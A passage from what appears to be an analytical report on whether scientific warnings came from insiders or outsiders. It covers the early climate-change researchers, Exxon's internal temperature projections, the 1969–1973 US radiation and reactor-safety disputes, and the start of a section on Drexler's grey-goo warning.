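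He then checked whether the world had warmed by examining about 200 station records, most of them from a published collection called *World Weather Records*. According to the IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, he rejected the few that looked defective, dropped two Arctic stations because he had none in the Antarctic to balance them, and averaged the remaining 147. He did the sums by hand. He also compared urban and rural stations to see whether growing towns had raised the temperature readings, and found no such effect.

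Callendar's abstract gives the observed warming as 0.005 °C a year. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, put the trend in his data slightly higher, at 0.06 °C a decade. That difference explains why some accounts say he attributed two thirds of the warming to carbon dioxide and others say about half.

Callendar's temperature record has held up better than the rest of his paper. Hawkins and Jones compared it with a modern record built from as many as 2,000 stations and found a correlation of 0.81 over the years both cover. The longer series he published in 1961 reaches 0.92. His radiation calculation was in some ways a step back from Arrhenius's. He held the air temperature fixed while the ground warmed, and he left out the extra heat trapped by the additional water vapour in warmer air, which Arrhenius had included. He also assumed that emissions would stay constant,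 but they have since grown roughly exponentially.

Callendar was probably also wrong about the warming of his own time. Archer and Pierrehumbert write that human influence did not rise above natural variability until the 1970s. Hawkins and Jones accept that human activity contributed to the early warming, along with the sun, a natural fluctuation and recovery from large volcanic eruptions. They think Callendar was slightly lucky that natural factors added to the trend he was looking for.

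### The reply, and whether he gave a warning

Callendar presented the paper to the Royal Meteorological Society in February 1938. He opened by predicting that few people familiar with the atmosphere would admit that human activity could affect anything so large. Perkowitz (2021), in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate*, reports that Sir George Simpson, director of the Meteorological Office, responded by calling the parallel rise of carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence". Simpson added that a non-expert could not properly appreciate how the movement of the atmosphere affects its absorption of radiation.

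Perkowitz suspects that the meteorologists thought less of the work because its author was an engineer working alone at home. Simpson's second remark supports this suspicion. The other commentators asked sensible questions about the radiation physics and the accuracy of the carbon dioxide measurements. One asked for more on how carbon moves between air and sea, and Callendar answered that he had no room for his notes on that subject, which were eight times as long as the rest of the paper. The society also printed the paper in its journal, and journals printed some three dozen more of his papers before he died in 1964. Scientists largely dismissed his conclusion about carbon dioxide until better measurements of infrared absorption arrived, some of which were his own. According to Climate Lab Book, a blog by Hawkins, land temperatures then fell slightly until about 1975, which gave people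 a further reason for doubt.

For scoring purposes, the establishment in 1938 was the Meteorological Office and the academic meteorologists around it, because British officials relied on them for all weather matters. Callendar was outside it by credentials, field, employment and funding, which put him further outside than all but a few people in this history. He counted as an insider only on stance, because he did not campaign for anything.

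Callendar may not have been a warner at all. A warning, as defined here, is a claim of serious harm, but he ended his paper by writing that burning fossil fuel "is likely to prove beneficial to mankind in several ways". Farmers could grow crops further north, plants would grow faster with more carbon dioxide, and the glaciers would not return. He was right about the mechanism but mistaken about whether people should worry about it, so counting him among outsiders whose warnings came true would credit him with a warning he did not give. Leaving him out entirely would overlook his revival of the mechanism on which the later warnings rested. He is better recorded, like Lovelock, as an outsider who made a discovery.

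### Plass, Revelle and Suess

Gilbert Plass was a physicist with a doctorate from Princeton who worked on infrared radiation at Johns Hopkins University with US Navy funding. In 1956 he used new absorption measurements and an early computer to recalculate how much warming would result from doubling carbon dioxide, and got 3.6 °C. He wrote that the warming would become an increasingly serious problem as industry grew, which makes him a better candidate than Callendar for the first warner in this case. Like Callendar, who was an amateur, Plass mistakenly held the air temperature fixed and left out the extra water vapour.

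Roger Revelle directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, where Hans Suess also worked. In 1957 they described the burning of fossil fuel as a large-scale geophysical experiment. They were curious about the result and did not predict any particular damage, so their paper isn't clearly a warning either. Archer and Pierrehumbert judge that Callendar was ahead of them on one important point, how fast the ocean takes up carbon dioxide. Callendar had assumed that the deep ocean turns over in 2,000 to 5,000 years (a modern estimate is about 1,000) and would therefore take up the gas slowly. Revelle and Suess concluded that the sea would take it up in about a decade.

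All three men were insiders by credentials and field. Plass had already published on how atmospheric gases absorb infrared, Revelle on the chemistry of carbon in seawater, and Suess on radioactive carbon in the air. Revelle and Suess were also insiders by employment, because Revelle advised the Navy and helped plan the government's research. Plass held a university post but no advisory one, so he was an outsider by employment under the strict rule applied to Rowland.

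The four men are useful to compare because they made related claims within twenty years of each other. Callendar waited about that long to be taken seriously, while Plass found readers quickly. Plass's higher standing may explain some of the difference, but he also had far better absorption data, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

### Hansen, before and after

*Raising the Alarm*, a history dissertation (Henderson, 2014), studies a group of leading American scientists who disapproved of alarm in the 1970s. The group included Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences; Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*; Frank Press, who became President Carter's science adviser; and the physicist S. Fred Singer. They placed themselves between the environmental movement and the business groups that opposed regulation. They complained that some colleagues used their credentials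 to promote policies based on personal values, and they were harsher about "prophets of doom", who they thought ignored technical uncertainty and sought headlines. They feared that the public would stop trusting science. A scientist with a doctorate, a post and a federal grant could therefore lose standing with them just by sounding frightened.

James Hansen studied physics and astronomy at the University of Iowa and wrote his doctorate on the atmosphere of Venus before joining NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, which he directed from 1981. On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave, he told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation, and that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate.

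His first public warning came earlier, in 1981, when he and his colleagues projected in *Science* that the warming would emerge from natural variability by the end of the century. He should be scored as of that date, when he was an insider on every dimension. His scores for 1988 are the same. Like Rowland, he had come from another subject, but by 1981 he had been publishing on the Earth's climate for several years, whereas Rowland gave his warning within months of starting work on the atmosphere. Government employment did expose him to some pressure. In 1989 the White House budget office altered the text of testimony he was about to give, and he told the senators about the change.

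Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, quote skill scores for the projections Hansen gave the senators in 1988. A skill score compares a projection's error with the error of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, one no better than the no-change forecast scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. Hansen's three projections, each for a different path of future emissions, score between 38 and 66 percent, which means their errors were roughly one-third to three-fifths as large as the no-change forecast's. He correctly projected the direction of change but overestimated its speed.

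Hansen later became an activist. Police arrested him in 2009 at a protest against a coal company in West Virginia, and in 2013 he retired from NASA to campaign and to support lawsuits against the government. By then he was an outsider in stance, employment and funding, which came from private donors. Scoring him as of 2013 would credit an insider's warning to campaigners, the same mistake as scoring Rowland as of 1980.

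By then some critics also treated his inside position as a reason to distrust him. They argued that climate scientists exaggerate because frightening results bring them attention and grants. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues tested this claim in *Climate change prediction* (2013) by comparing IPCC projections with later measurements. The panel's 2001 report had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperature rose at a rate in the upper part of the projected range. The panel's first report, in 1990, had projected too much warming, but more of the errors were underestimates. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones, though they concede that only a handful of such comparisons exist. If they are right, the risk with a warning from inside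 the establishment is that it understates the danger.

### Three eminent critics

William Nierenberg was a nuclear physicist who ran Scripps, Revelle's old institution, from 1965 to 1986. In the early 1980s the National Academy asked him to chair its committee on carbon dioxide. In its 1983 report, the committee accepted that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by a few degrees, but advised the government to fund more research before acting on fuel. Oreskes and other historians have accused Nierenberg of hiding the committee scientists' worries behind a complacent summary, and his son has published a rebuttal. Nierenberg had published no climate research, so he was an outsider by field. He was an insider by every other criterion, including employment, because he chaired the committee that advised officials.

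Frederick Seitz was even better known. He helped found solid-state physics and had been president of the National Academy and Rockefeller University. In 1984 he, Nierenberg and the astronomer Robert Jastrow set up the George C. Marshall Institute to defend President Reagan's missile defence plan, which many American physicists opposed. The three turned to the climate in a 1989 report that attributed most of the past century's warming to the sun. The sun has not brightened since then, and the warming has continued. Seitz was an outsider by field, by employment (he had retired), by funding (conservative foundations paid for the institute) and probably by stance. His earlier work distributing research money for a tobacco company, which often comes up in arguments about him, doesn't affect the score because tobacco firms did not develop the technology in dispute.

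Richard Lindzen is an atmospheric scientist who explained how the sun's daily heating drives tides in the upper air. He was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in his thirties and held a chair at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the same department as Jule Charney, who had led the Academy's first review of carbon dioxide in 1979. From about 1989, Lindzen argued that clouds and water vapour would limit the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about a degree or less. He was then still an insider on all five dimensions. He became an outsider by stance in 1992, when he attacked the case for controlling emissions in a magazine published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation. He still served as a lead author on the IPCC's 2001 report.

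The world has since warmed by more than a degree with carbon dioxide only about halfway to doubling, so Lindzen's estimate looks much too low. But he had at least as much expertise as Hansen, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain all the critics. Federal grants paid for both men's research.

### Counting the experts

Three people are too few to prove much, and several researchers have tried counting larger groups. Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert credibility in climate change*, collected 1,372 researchers who had signed public statements about climate change. They separated those who were convinced by the evidence for a human cause from those who were not, then counted each person's papers on climate. The Journalist's Resource reports that 908 had published at least 20, and the comparison of expertise covers these. About four in five of the unconvinced had published fewer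 than 20, compared with fewer than one in ten of the convinced.

Discover's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* reports that 97 to 98 percent of the most active authors accepted the main conclusions of the IPCC. Kirshenbaum's *'Doubters' of Climate Change Lack Scientific Expertise* (2010) reports that convinced researchers above the minimum had about twice as many climate papers as the unconvinced. Anderegg and colleagues also compared citations for each person's four most cited papers on any subject. *Study* (2010), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, puts that difference at 64 percent in favour of the convinced.

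Critics objected that the two groups were artificial. Scientific American pointed out that John Christy, who measures temperature by satellite, was on a senator's list of dissenters and had also helped to prepare the IPCC's 2007 report. Anderegg and colleagues replied on RealClimate that only three of the 1,372 researchers fell into both groups, and that two of those had signed a statement they did not support. This answers the objection about overlap, but it doesn't account for people who signed nothing. The 97 percent is therefore a share of those willing to take a public position, not of the whole field.

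A sceptic can also reply that the counts are circular. If referees reject papers that doubt the consensus, doubters will publish fewer papers whether or not they are right. Lovelock and Allaby made the same complaint about American referees during the ozone dispute. The citation count is less open to this objection because it includes work on other subjects, but other researchers may also cite a doubter less because of his doubts. The counts show that the unconvinced were mostly outsiders by field, but judging whether they were wrong requires temperature records.

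Scientific American quotes Anderegg's view that a physicist or geologist with a doctorate is "a scientist, but not a climate scientist", and so unlikely to have an expert opinion on the climate. He is using the field dimension as a rule about whom to believe. Anderegg was a doctoral student in biology at the time, so his own rule would put him outside the field, although his paper was about publication records, which he could count without knowing climatology.

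A later study defined climate expertise more narrowly. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (2019) compares 386 "contrarians" with 386 climate scientists. The contrarians came from three lists: speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes the danger; people profiled by a website that criticises such sceptics; and lead authors of a rival to the IPCC's report. The scientists were the 386 with the most citations in a database of papers on climate change. This selection guaranteed a large gap in scientific authority between the two groups. According to the study's *Addendum*, work in a nearby subject such as meteorology did not count. Under that rule, the meteorologists who judged Callendar in 1938 might have had no authority on climate.

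The Oregon petition shows how few critics with scientific credentials may have trained in the relevant field. It began in 1998 with a covering letter from Seitz and urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The accompanying article used the typeface and format of the National Academy's journal, and the Academy publicly dissociated itself. Anyone with a degree in a scientific subject could sign. The organisers count 31,487 signatures, 9,029 of them from people with doctorates. By their own breakdown, 39 signers trained in climatology, or about one in 800.

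So the petition's signatories can be described as nine thousand scientists with doctorates who doubt the danger, or as 39 climatologists. Both figures come from the organisers. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995, an earlier document, had 105 signatories. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* notes that many of them worked in subjects unrelated to climate and that 12 denied having signed it.

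### Exxon's own projections

Fossil fuel companies also employed climate researchers. In 2015 journalists found internal documents showing that Exxon scientists had told their managers since 1977 that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet dangerously. Supran and colleagues examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists and found 16 separate projections of global temperature, dated 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic partners, and four came from outside work that company scientists had passed on to management.

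Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, and did so in two ways. One was simply the warming per decade. The other corrected for wrong guesses about future emissions, since a modeller may understand the climate perfectly well and still fail to foresee how much coal people will burn. For this they divided the warming by the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap per square metre of the Earth's surface. For carbon dioxide the usual approximation is:

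change in forcing = 5.35 × ln(later concentration ÷ earlier concentration)

Because of the logarithm, every doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount, 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Multiplying the model's warming per watt by 3.7 gives its implied warming for a doubling, and the same calculation works for the real world.

In the simple comparison, 10 of the 16 projections (63 percent) agreed with the observations within the statistical uncertainty. Counting each graph or table once, regardless of how many emission paths it shows, gives 10 of 12 (83 percent). In the corrected comparison, 75 percent agreed by either count. The projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 °C in 18 academic and government models of the same era. The average skill score was 67 percent overall and 72 percent for the company's own models, so the best of Exxon's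 work did at least as well as Hansen's. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted far too much warming.

Exxon's chief executives told the public something different from what its scientists had told management. Lee Raymond said in 1999 that climate projections rested on unproven models or on "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. An Exxon model of 1982 had put the difference at 1.3 °C. Raymond also used the argument from past warnings, saying in 1997 that some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Only about 14 percent of the scientific papers published between 1965 and 1977 had anticipated cooling, and Exxon's own scientists had told management in 1977 to expect warming.

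Two of the three investigators, Supran and Oreskes, disclose that they have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell shares in those companies. Oreskes is also an author of the study of IPCC caution above and of *Merchants of Doubt*, so much of this history depends on one scholar's reading. But the comparison uses published temperature records and documents that anyone can consult. A fairer criticism is that the phrase "Exxon knew" exaggerates how exclusive the company's knowledge was. Five of the twelve documents were publicly available scientific papers, and the company's scientists knew about as much as the university scientists with whom they often worked.

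The internal memos weren't public, so they weren't warnings in the sense used here. The employees who wrote them told their employer something unwelcome, as the O-ring engineers did, and were outsiders by employment and funding, as DuPont's chemists were. Their forecasts went against the company's interest, which is some reason to trust them. Raymond drew his salary from the same company, and his statements served its interest.

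### Outsiders on both sides

Callendar, who had no degree, post or grant, saw the warming decades before the professionals accepted it, so his case can be used to defend outsiders. The cases of Nierenberg and Seitz, the best-known doubters, can be used to dismiss outsiders, because both were physicists commenting on a subject they had never studied. Unlike Callendar, though, they had more credentials than almost anyone.

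Neither side gets a clean result by keeping to one dimension, either. On field, Callendar is an outsider together with the two physicists, and he was right about the mechanism while they played down the danger. On credentials he is the only outsider among the people named here, until someone adds the two thirds of the Oregon signers who had no doctorate. On stance Hansen and Lindzen both ended up outside, on opposite sides of the question. (Whether critics of a warning should be counted along with warners is a separate matter.)

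The table scores each person as of the first public statement for which this report includes him. Exxon's modellers are scored as of their first peer-reviewed projection, in 1985, though they had already published other work on the subject. The last column combines the two entries for independence from the developers. Callendar's entry in that column is doubtful because he earned his living from research on steam, and most steam engines burned coal.

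| Person and date | Credentials | Field | Employment | Funding | Stance | Independent of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callendar, 1938 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside | Funding yes, employment doubtful |
| Plass, 1956 | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Yes |
| Revelle and Suess, 1957 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Yes |
| Hansen, 1981 and 1988 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Yes |
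| Hansen, after 2013 | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Yes |
| Nierenberg, 1983 | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Yes |
| Seitz, 1989 | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Probably outside | Yes |
| Lindzen, 1989 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside (outside from 1992) | Yes |
| Exxon's modellers, 1985 | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside | No |

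## Radiation and reactor safety warnings in the United States, 1969 to 1973

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin were scientists at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for their research. Like Exxon's modellers, they worked for an organisation with an interest in the technology they studied, but they took their findings to the United States Senate. In 1969 they claimed that the radiation dose the government allowed the public to receive would cause thousands of cancers a year. Two years later Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford asked whether the AEC's reactors could survive a broken pipe. Kendall was a particle physicist and Ford was an economist in his twenties, and neither had worked on reactors.

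Congress set up the AEC in 1946 to run what a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a virtual government monopoly of atomic technology. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors, and the AEC then had to both promote nuclear power and make sure it was safe. Until it was disbanded in 1975, the AEC therefore belonged to both the establishment and the developers, as NASA did with the shuttle.

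### From a dose limit to a number of cancers

The federal limit on the population's average radiation dose, excluding natural and medical sources, was 0.17 rad a year. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. For X-rays and gamma rays it is practically the same as a rem, which also accounts for the type of radiation.) Natural sources gave people about 0.1 rad a year and medical X-rays about 0.05.

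Gofman and Tamplin assumed that everyone in the country received the full 0.17 rads a year, or about 5 rads over the first thirty years of life. From studies of atomic bomb survivors and of patients treated with X-rays, they estimated that each rad raises a person's yearly chance of cancer by about 1 percent of its ordinary value, so 5 rads would raise it by 5 percent. The hundred million or so Americans over thirty had about 280,000 new cancers a year, and 5 percent of that is 14,000. Including younger people brought the total to 16,000 extra cases a year, which they called a minimum. They later doubled their estimate of the risk per rad and gave a figure of 32,000 deaths.

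The sum assumes that risk stays proportional to dose, with no threshold below which radiation is harmless. Nobody had observed this at doses as low as 0.17 rad a year. In *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, a supplement to their Senate testimony that November, Gofman and Tamplin (1969) attacked one of the main supports for the official limits, the record of people who had taken radium into their bodies. Many were women who had painted watch dials and licked their brushes to a point. Dozens of the heavily exposed died of bone cancer, while the lightly exposed seemed to escape it, which some specialists took as a sign of a threshold. But if a proportional rule predicts only half a case in a small group, finding no cases is little evidence against the rule.

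The AEC objected that reactors would never expose the whole population to anything near the limit. All nuclear activities together had so far exposed it to less than a tenth of the limit, mostly through fallout from weapons tests. Gofman and Tamplin answered that if the industry didn't need so high a limit, it could give it up, and they asked for one at least ten times lower.

In November 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published its own estimate. Using the same dose, 5 rem over thirty years, and also assuming that risk was proportional to dose, it estimated between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, with about 6,000 most likely. The range is wide because the committee calculated the figure in several ways. In an absolute model, each rem adds a fixed number of cancers per million people, whatever their ordinary risk. In a relative model, each rem multiplies the ordinary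 risk, so it adds far more cancers among the old, who already get most cancers. The lowest estimate came from the absolute model, and the highest from the relative model with the extra risk lasting for life. Gofman and Tamplin had used a relative model.

Their estimate of 16,000 was for cases, whereas the Academy's upper figure, which is almost the same number, was for deaths. If somewhat more than half of the cases were fatal, 16,000 cases would mean 8,000 to 10,000 deaths, well within the Academy's range. Their later estimate of 32,000 deaths is twice the top of that range and about five times the Academy's preferred estimate. The Academy's figures therefore support the first calculation fairly well and the second poorly. People who say the Academy vindicated or refuted the pair usually have only one of these calculations in mind.

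The committee also judged the limit unnecessarily high, as Gofman and Tamplin had. But the AEC's argument about actual exposures had merit. If reactors raised the average dose by 0.001 rem a year instead of 0.17, the same proportional rule would give about 35 deaths instead of 6,000.

### Staff, money and posts

Gofman had come to Livermore from Berkeley in the early 1960s to set up its biomedical programme. In an oral history on the website of ORAU, a consortium of universities that works for the Department of Energy, he recalled being assured at the time, "Jack, all we want is the truth." He also said that he and Tamplin were ostracized after 1969 and that the AEC sanctioned him for his public dissent. Both men said that the laboratory took away most of Tamplin's research staff and that the AEC later withdrew the money for Gofman's work on chromosomes and cancer. Gofman left Livermore in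 1973 and went back to Berkeley. By 1974 Tamplin was working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

The AEC and the laboratory denied any reprisal and attributed the cuts to smaller budgets and changed research priorities. Both accounts may be partly true, because a laboratory short of money still has to choose whose group to shrink. Gofman and Tamplin depended on the agency they were criticizing for nearly everything except Gofman's professorship. Rowland, by contrast, kept his chair and his grants after his warning about CFCs, although he was shut out of meetings.

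### The core-cooling hearings

*Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a book on how scientists influence the American government, tells the story of Kendall and Ford in the chapter *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*. Primack and von Hippel were physicists who admired Kendall and Ford, and they wrote before anyone knew how well the reactors would perform, so their verdicts need some discounting. But they quote the record of the hearings at length.

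Ford had earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Harvard in 1970 and was studying the costs of different ways of generating electricity. In the spring of 1971 he noticed that the public had thirty days to request a hearing on the licence for the Pilgrim reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took the matter to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group formed at MIT in 1969, and together they filed a petition a few hours before the deadline. A citizens' group in Chicago then told them about tests that had gone wrong in Idaho.

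The tests concerned what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. Shutting down the reactor stops uranium atoms from splitting, but the fragments of atoms that have already split keep decaying, and in a large reactor this decay alone gives off enough heat to melt the core. If a pipe broke and the water escaped, an emergency system would have to flood the core again within about a minute. Otherwise a hundred tons of fuel could melt through the steel vessel in about an hour and through the concrete floor in about a day.

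Engineers had designed the emergency cooling system almost entirely from simplified calculations by computer programs. Late in 1970 the AEC's testing station in Idaho checked the programs against a small physical model, and escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break that had drained the original water. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the programs had not predicted this result. Programs of the same kind were the evidence that real systems would work.

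In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling, which every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet. The UCS group began checking them. Kendall later admitted that he was unsure at first of the basic differences between the two main types of American reactor. But he knew the physics, and the AEC's reports were unclassified. He found that the rules assumed the core would keep its shape without water. In tests at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, fuel rods had swollen, buckled and burst hundreds of degrees below the temperature the rules allowed. Kendall calculated that about 85 percent of the rods might swell enough to block 70 to 100 percent of the channels the water had to pass through. When he, Ford and a colleague took this to Oak Ridge in November, a senior manager there reported to Washington that Kendall had used the laboratory's data properly,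 within the limits of its accuracy.

The AEC opened national hearings in January 1972. Ford questioned witnesses on behalf of a coalition of environmental groups. Lawyers for the reactor manufacturers and the utilities objected that he had no technical qualifications, and a member of the hearing board called him an "instant expert", but the board let him continue. The AEC released internal memos under threat of a lawsuit, and these were more damaging than anything the UCS had written. Morris Rosen headed the branch that analysed reactor systems. He and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had told the AEC before it issued the rules that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling well enough to license reactors based on those predictions. Colmar testified that the rules were "a triumph of hope over reason".

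Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that wrote the rules, said that lowering one variable in the programs by 20 percent might change the result from an acceptable cooling system to one that could not prevent a meltdown. Others thought a 20 percent difference was within the error of measurement. His chairman disagreed with him, but conceded under questioning that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist who had worked on the fuel rods, read out the names of 28 colleagues in the AEC and its laboratories who shared his reservations.

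Some of these people suffered professionally for their doubts. Rosen was moved from his post to an advisory job in the month the hearings opened, and later left the AEC. Curtis Haire, who managed reactor safety research in Idaho, testified that the AEC's head of reactor development was inhibiting open discussion of safety in the laboratory's reports. He also lost his post, though his employer denied that this was a reprisal. These cases do not prove that the AEC punished Gofman and Tamplin, but they make the two men's account easier to believe.

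Kendall withstood nearly two weeks of cross-examination. When a lawyer for Westinghouse asked sarcastically whether anybody knew more about emergency cooling than he and Ford did, Ford said that they readily deferred to the engineers who had devoted themselves to the subject. Kendall said the engineers' problem was that "they are not heard", not that they were ignorant. If he was right, the hearings are poor evidence that outsiders see dangers that specialists miss. The AEC's own advisory committee on reactor safety had been asking for more research since 1966. The UCS made those doubts public, which the engineers had failed to do.

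### Outsiders who go to the public

Primack and von Hippel used "outsider" in another sense. In *Science*, von Hippel and Primack (1972) defined insiders as scientists who advise officials in the executive branch, and outsiders as scientists who take issues to the public and Congress. Their book extends this to the courts and administrative hearings. The terms describe what a scientist is doing rather than where he comes from, and Primack and von Hippel noted that one scientist can fill both roles at different times. Richard Garwin, for example, led a confidential review of the planned American supersonic airliner for President Nixon and then testified against the aircraft in Congress, using public sources.

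Primack and von Hippel's usage of "outsider" is closest to the stance dimension, but it covers more people. They count a scientist who describes a danger to a newspaper and asks for nothing as an outsider, although that scientist is an insider on stance. Their usage is also designed for studying whether speaking out works. In the chapter *When Outsiders Can Be Effective* they discuss timing, the press and credibility, which the UCS gained largely by quoting AEC-sponsored studies. An effective warning is not necessarily correct, though, and they admitted in 1972 that they could as easily have listed public protests that had little effect.

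Their one claim about accuracy is in *The Advisor's Dilemma*, the chapter on what advisers risk by speaking out, where they wrote that they knew of no adviser who had sought publicity for an unfounded concern. The claim had not been checked, and it is limited evidence that warnings were accurate, because advisers seldom went public and several of the dangers in the book, including the one from reactors, were still unsettled in 1974.

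Both pairs were outsiders by that usage once they took their criticism to Congress, the press or a public hearing, but the five dimensions distinguish one pair from the other. The establishment here is the AEC, its laboratories and the bodies that set radiation limits. The scores describe Gofman and Tamplin as of the autumn of 1969, and Kendall and Ford as of July 1971, when the UCS published its first report on emergency cooling.

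| Dimension | Gofman and Tamplin, 1969 | Kendall, 1971 | Ford, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Inside: both had doctorates | Inside: physics professor at MIT | Outside: bachelor's degree |
| Field | Inside: had studied fallout doses and chromosome damage | Outside: particle physics | Outside: economics |
| Employment | Inside: AEC laboratory | Outside: no post with the AEC | Outside, narrowly: brief AEC consultancy on economics |
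| Funding | Inside: AEC | Outside: environmental groups and private donations | Outside: the same |
| Stance | Outside: demanded a lower limit | Outside: had petitioned for a hearing | Outside: the same |
| Independent of developers | No | Yes | Yes, apart from the consultancy |

Gofman and Tamplin were outsiders only because they demanded a different policy. Their warnings went against their employer's interest, as warnings from employees of AI companies now sometimes do. Ford was an outsider on all five dimensions, but much of what he used came from Rosen and Rittenhouse, who were insiders on all five when they began to testify.

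### What later evidence settled

The AEC ruled on emergency cooling in December 1973, making the rules slightly stricter. Kendall had already dismissed the changes as largely cosmetic, and the AEC had already told its licensing boards to go ahead with seventeen new plants. The AEC also took reactor safety research away from the division that had neglected it. The UCS continued to criticize the agency, charging that a new AEC study seriously underestimated the hazards of accidents, as Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*.

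Larger tests in Idaho from late 1978 went better than the UCS had feared. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not settle whether emergency cooling would work, because the system started but the operators misread their instruments and cut back its flow. In 1988 the NRC relaxed the calculation rules, saying research had shown they were overcautious. Kendall and Ford were right that the AEC lacked the evidence to call its reactors safe, but if their warning meant that the cooling would fail, it has not been borne out.

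In 1971 the AEC proposed holding radiation doses near ordinary power reactors to about one percent of the general limit for individuals, and later rules lowered other limits too. But regulators can tighten a limit out of caution, so this doesn't show that Gofman and Tamplin had the risk right. Agreeing with them about low doses also doesn't mean accepting everything Gofman said later. In *Radiation from Medical Procedures in the Pathogenesis of Cancer*, he proposed that medical radiation was probably the principal cause of American cancer deaths in the twentieth century, a claim few specialists accept.

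The size of the risk at low doses is still disputed because it is hard to measure. In 2006 the Academy again endorsed the rule that risk is proportional to dose, with no threshold. It estimated that if 100 people each received an extra 10 rem, one would get cancer from it, while about 42 would get cancer from other causes. Detecting an increase that small requires enormous groups and good smoking records, and 10 rem is sixty times the yearly dose Gofman and Tamplin started from. A 2023 study of some 300,000 nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose roughly in proportion to dose, even among workers with low total doses. Opponents of the rule reply that cells repair slight damage and that the rule makes people afraid of trivial exposures. Most radiation protection bodies still use it, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on it.

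## The warning about self-replicating nanotechnology

Eric Drexler warned about a machine that nobody had built, unlike the reactors Kendall and Ford questioned, which were already running. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers, molecular devices that would hold reactive molecules in place as they bonded and could therefore make almost anything, including more assemblers. He expected them to bring cheap goods, cures for most diseases and the settlement of space. He also thought that assemblers able to feed on their surroundings could destroy life on Earth, an outcome he called grey goo.

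### A copy every thousand seconds

In a passage that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Drexler assumed a replicator of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second. It needs a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself. If only the first machine did any building, there would be 36 copies after ten hours. But the copies build too, so the population doubles every thousand seconds:

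number of replicators = 2^(seconds ÷ 1,000)

If one machine and its copies double in number every 1,000 seconds, there will be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. If their atoms are carbon, they will weigh about a milligram in total. At the same rate, they would weigh a ton after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38.

Drexler put this first replicator in a bottle of chemicals, which would run out long before then. The arithmetic shows how fast replicators would multiply while material and energy last, but Drexler's warning depends on machines being able to find both outdoors, which the arithmetic can't establish. He imagined tough artificial "bacteria", able to eat anything, that would spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

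Freitas later tried to quantify this in a paper on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for such technologies. Machines that take living matter apart give off heat. Freitas calculated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, they would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would give off more heat, and people would notice them sooner. He had to assume the machines' energy use because no such machine existed.

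### Drexler before and after his doctorate

Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, describes Drexler in 1986 as a research affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He had no doctorate, but in 1981 he had published a paper in the National Academy's journal on building complex molecules by positioning their parts mechanically. No specialty yet studied assemblers or their dangers, and officials weren't asking anyone about them, so strictly speaking there was no establishment. The nearest equivalent is the university chemists and physicists who advised federal agencies on neighbouring subjects.

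Drexler gave the warning in 1986, five years before he received a doctorate from MIT in molecular nanotechnology, a subject he had largely created himself. He turned his thesis into *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on molecular machinery. Admirers who call him an MIT-trained expert are right about the 1990s, when he defended the idea, but not about when he gave the warning.

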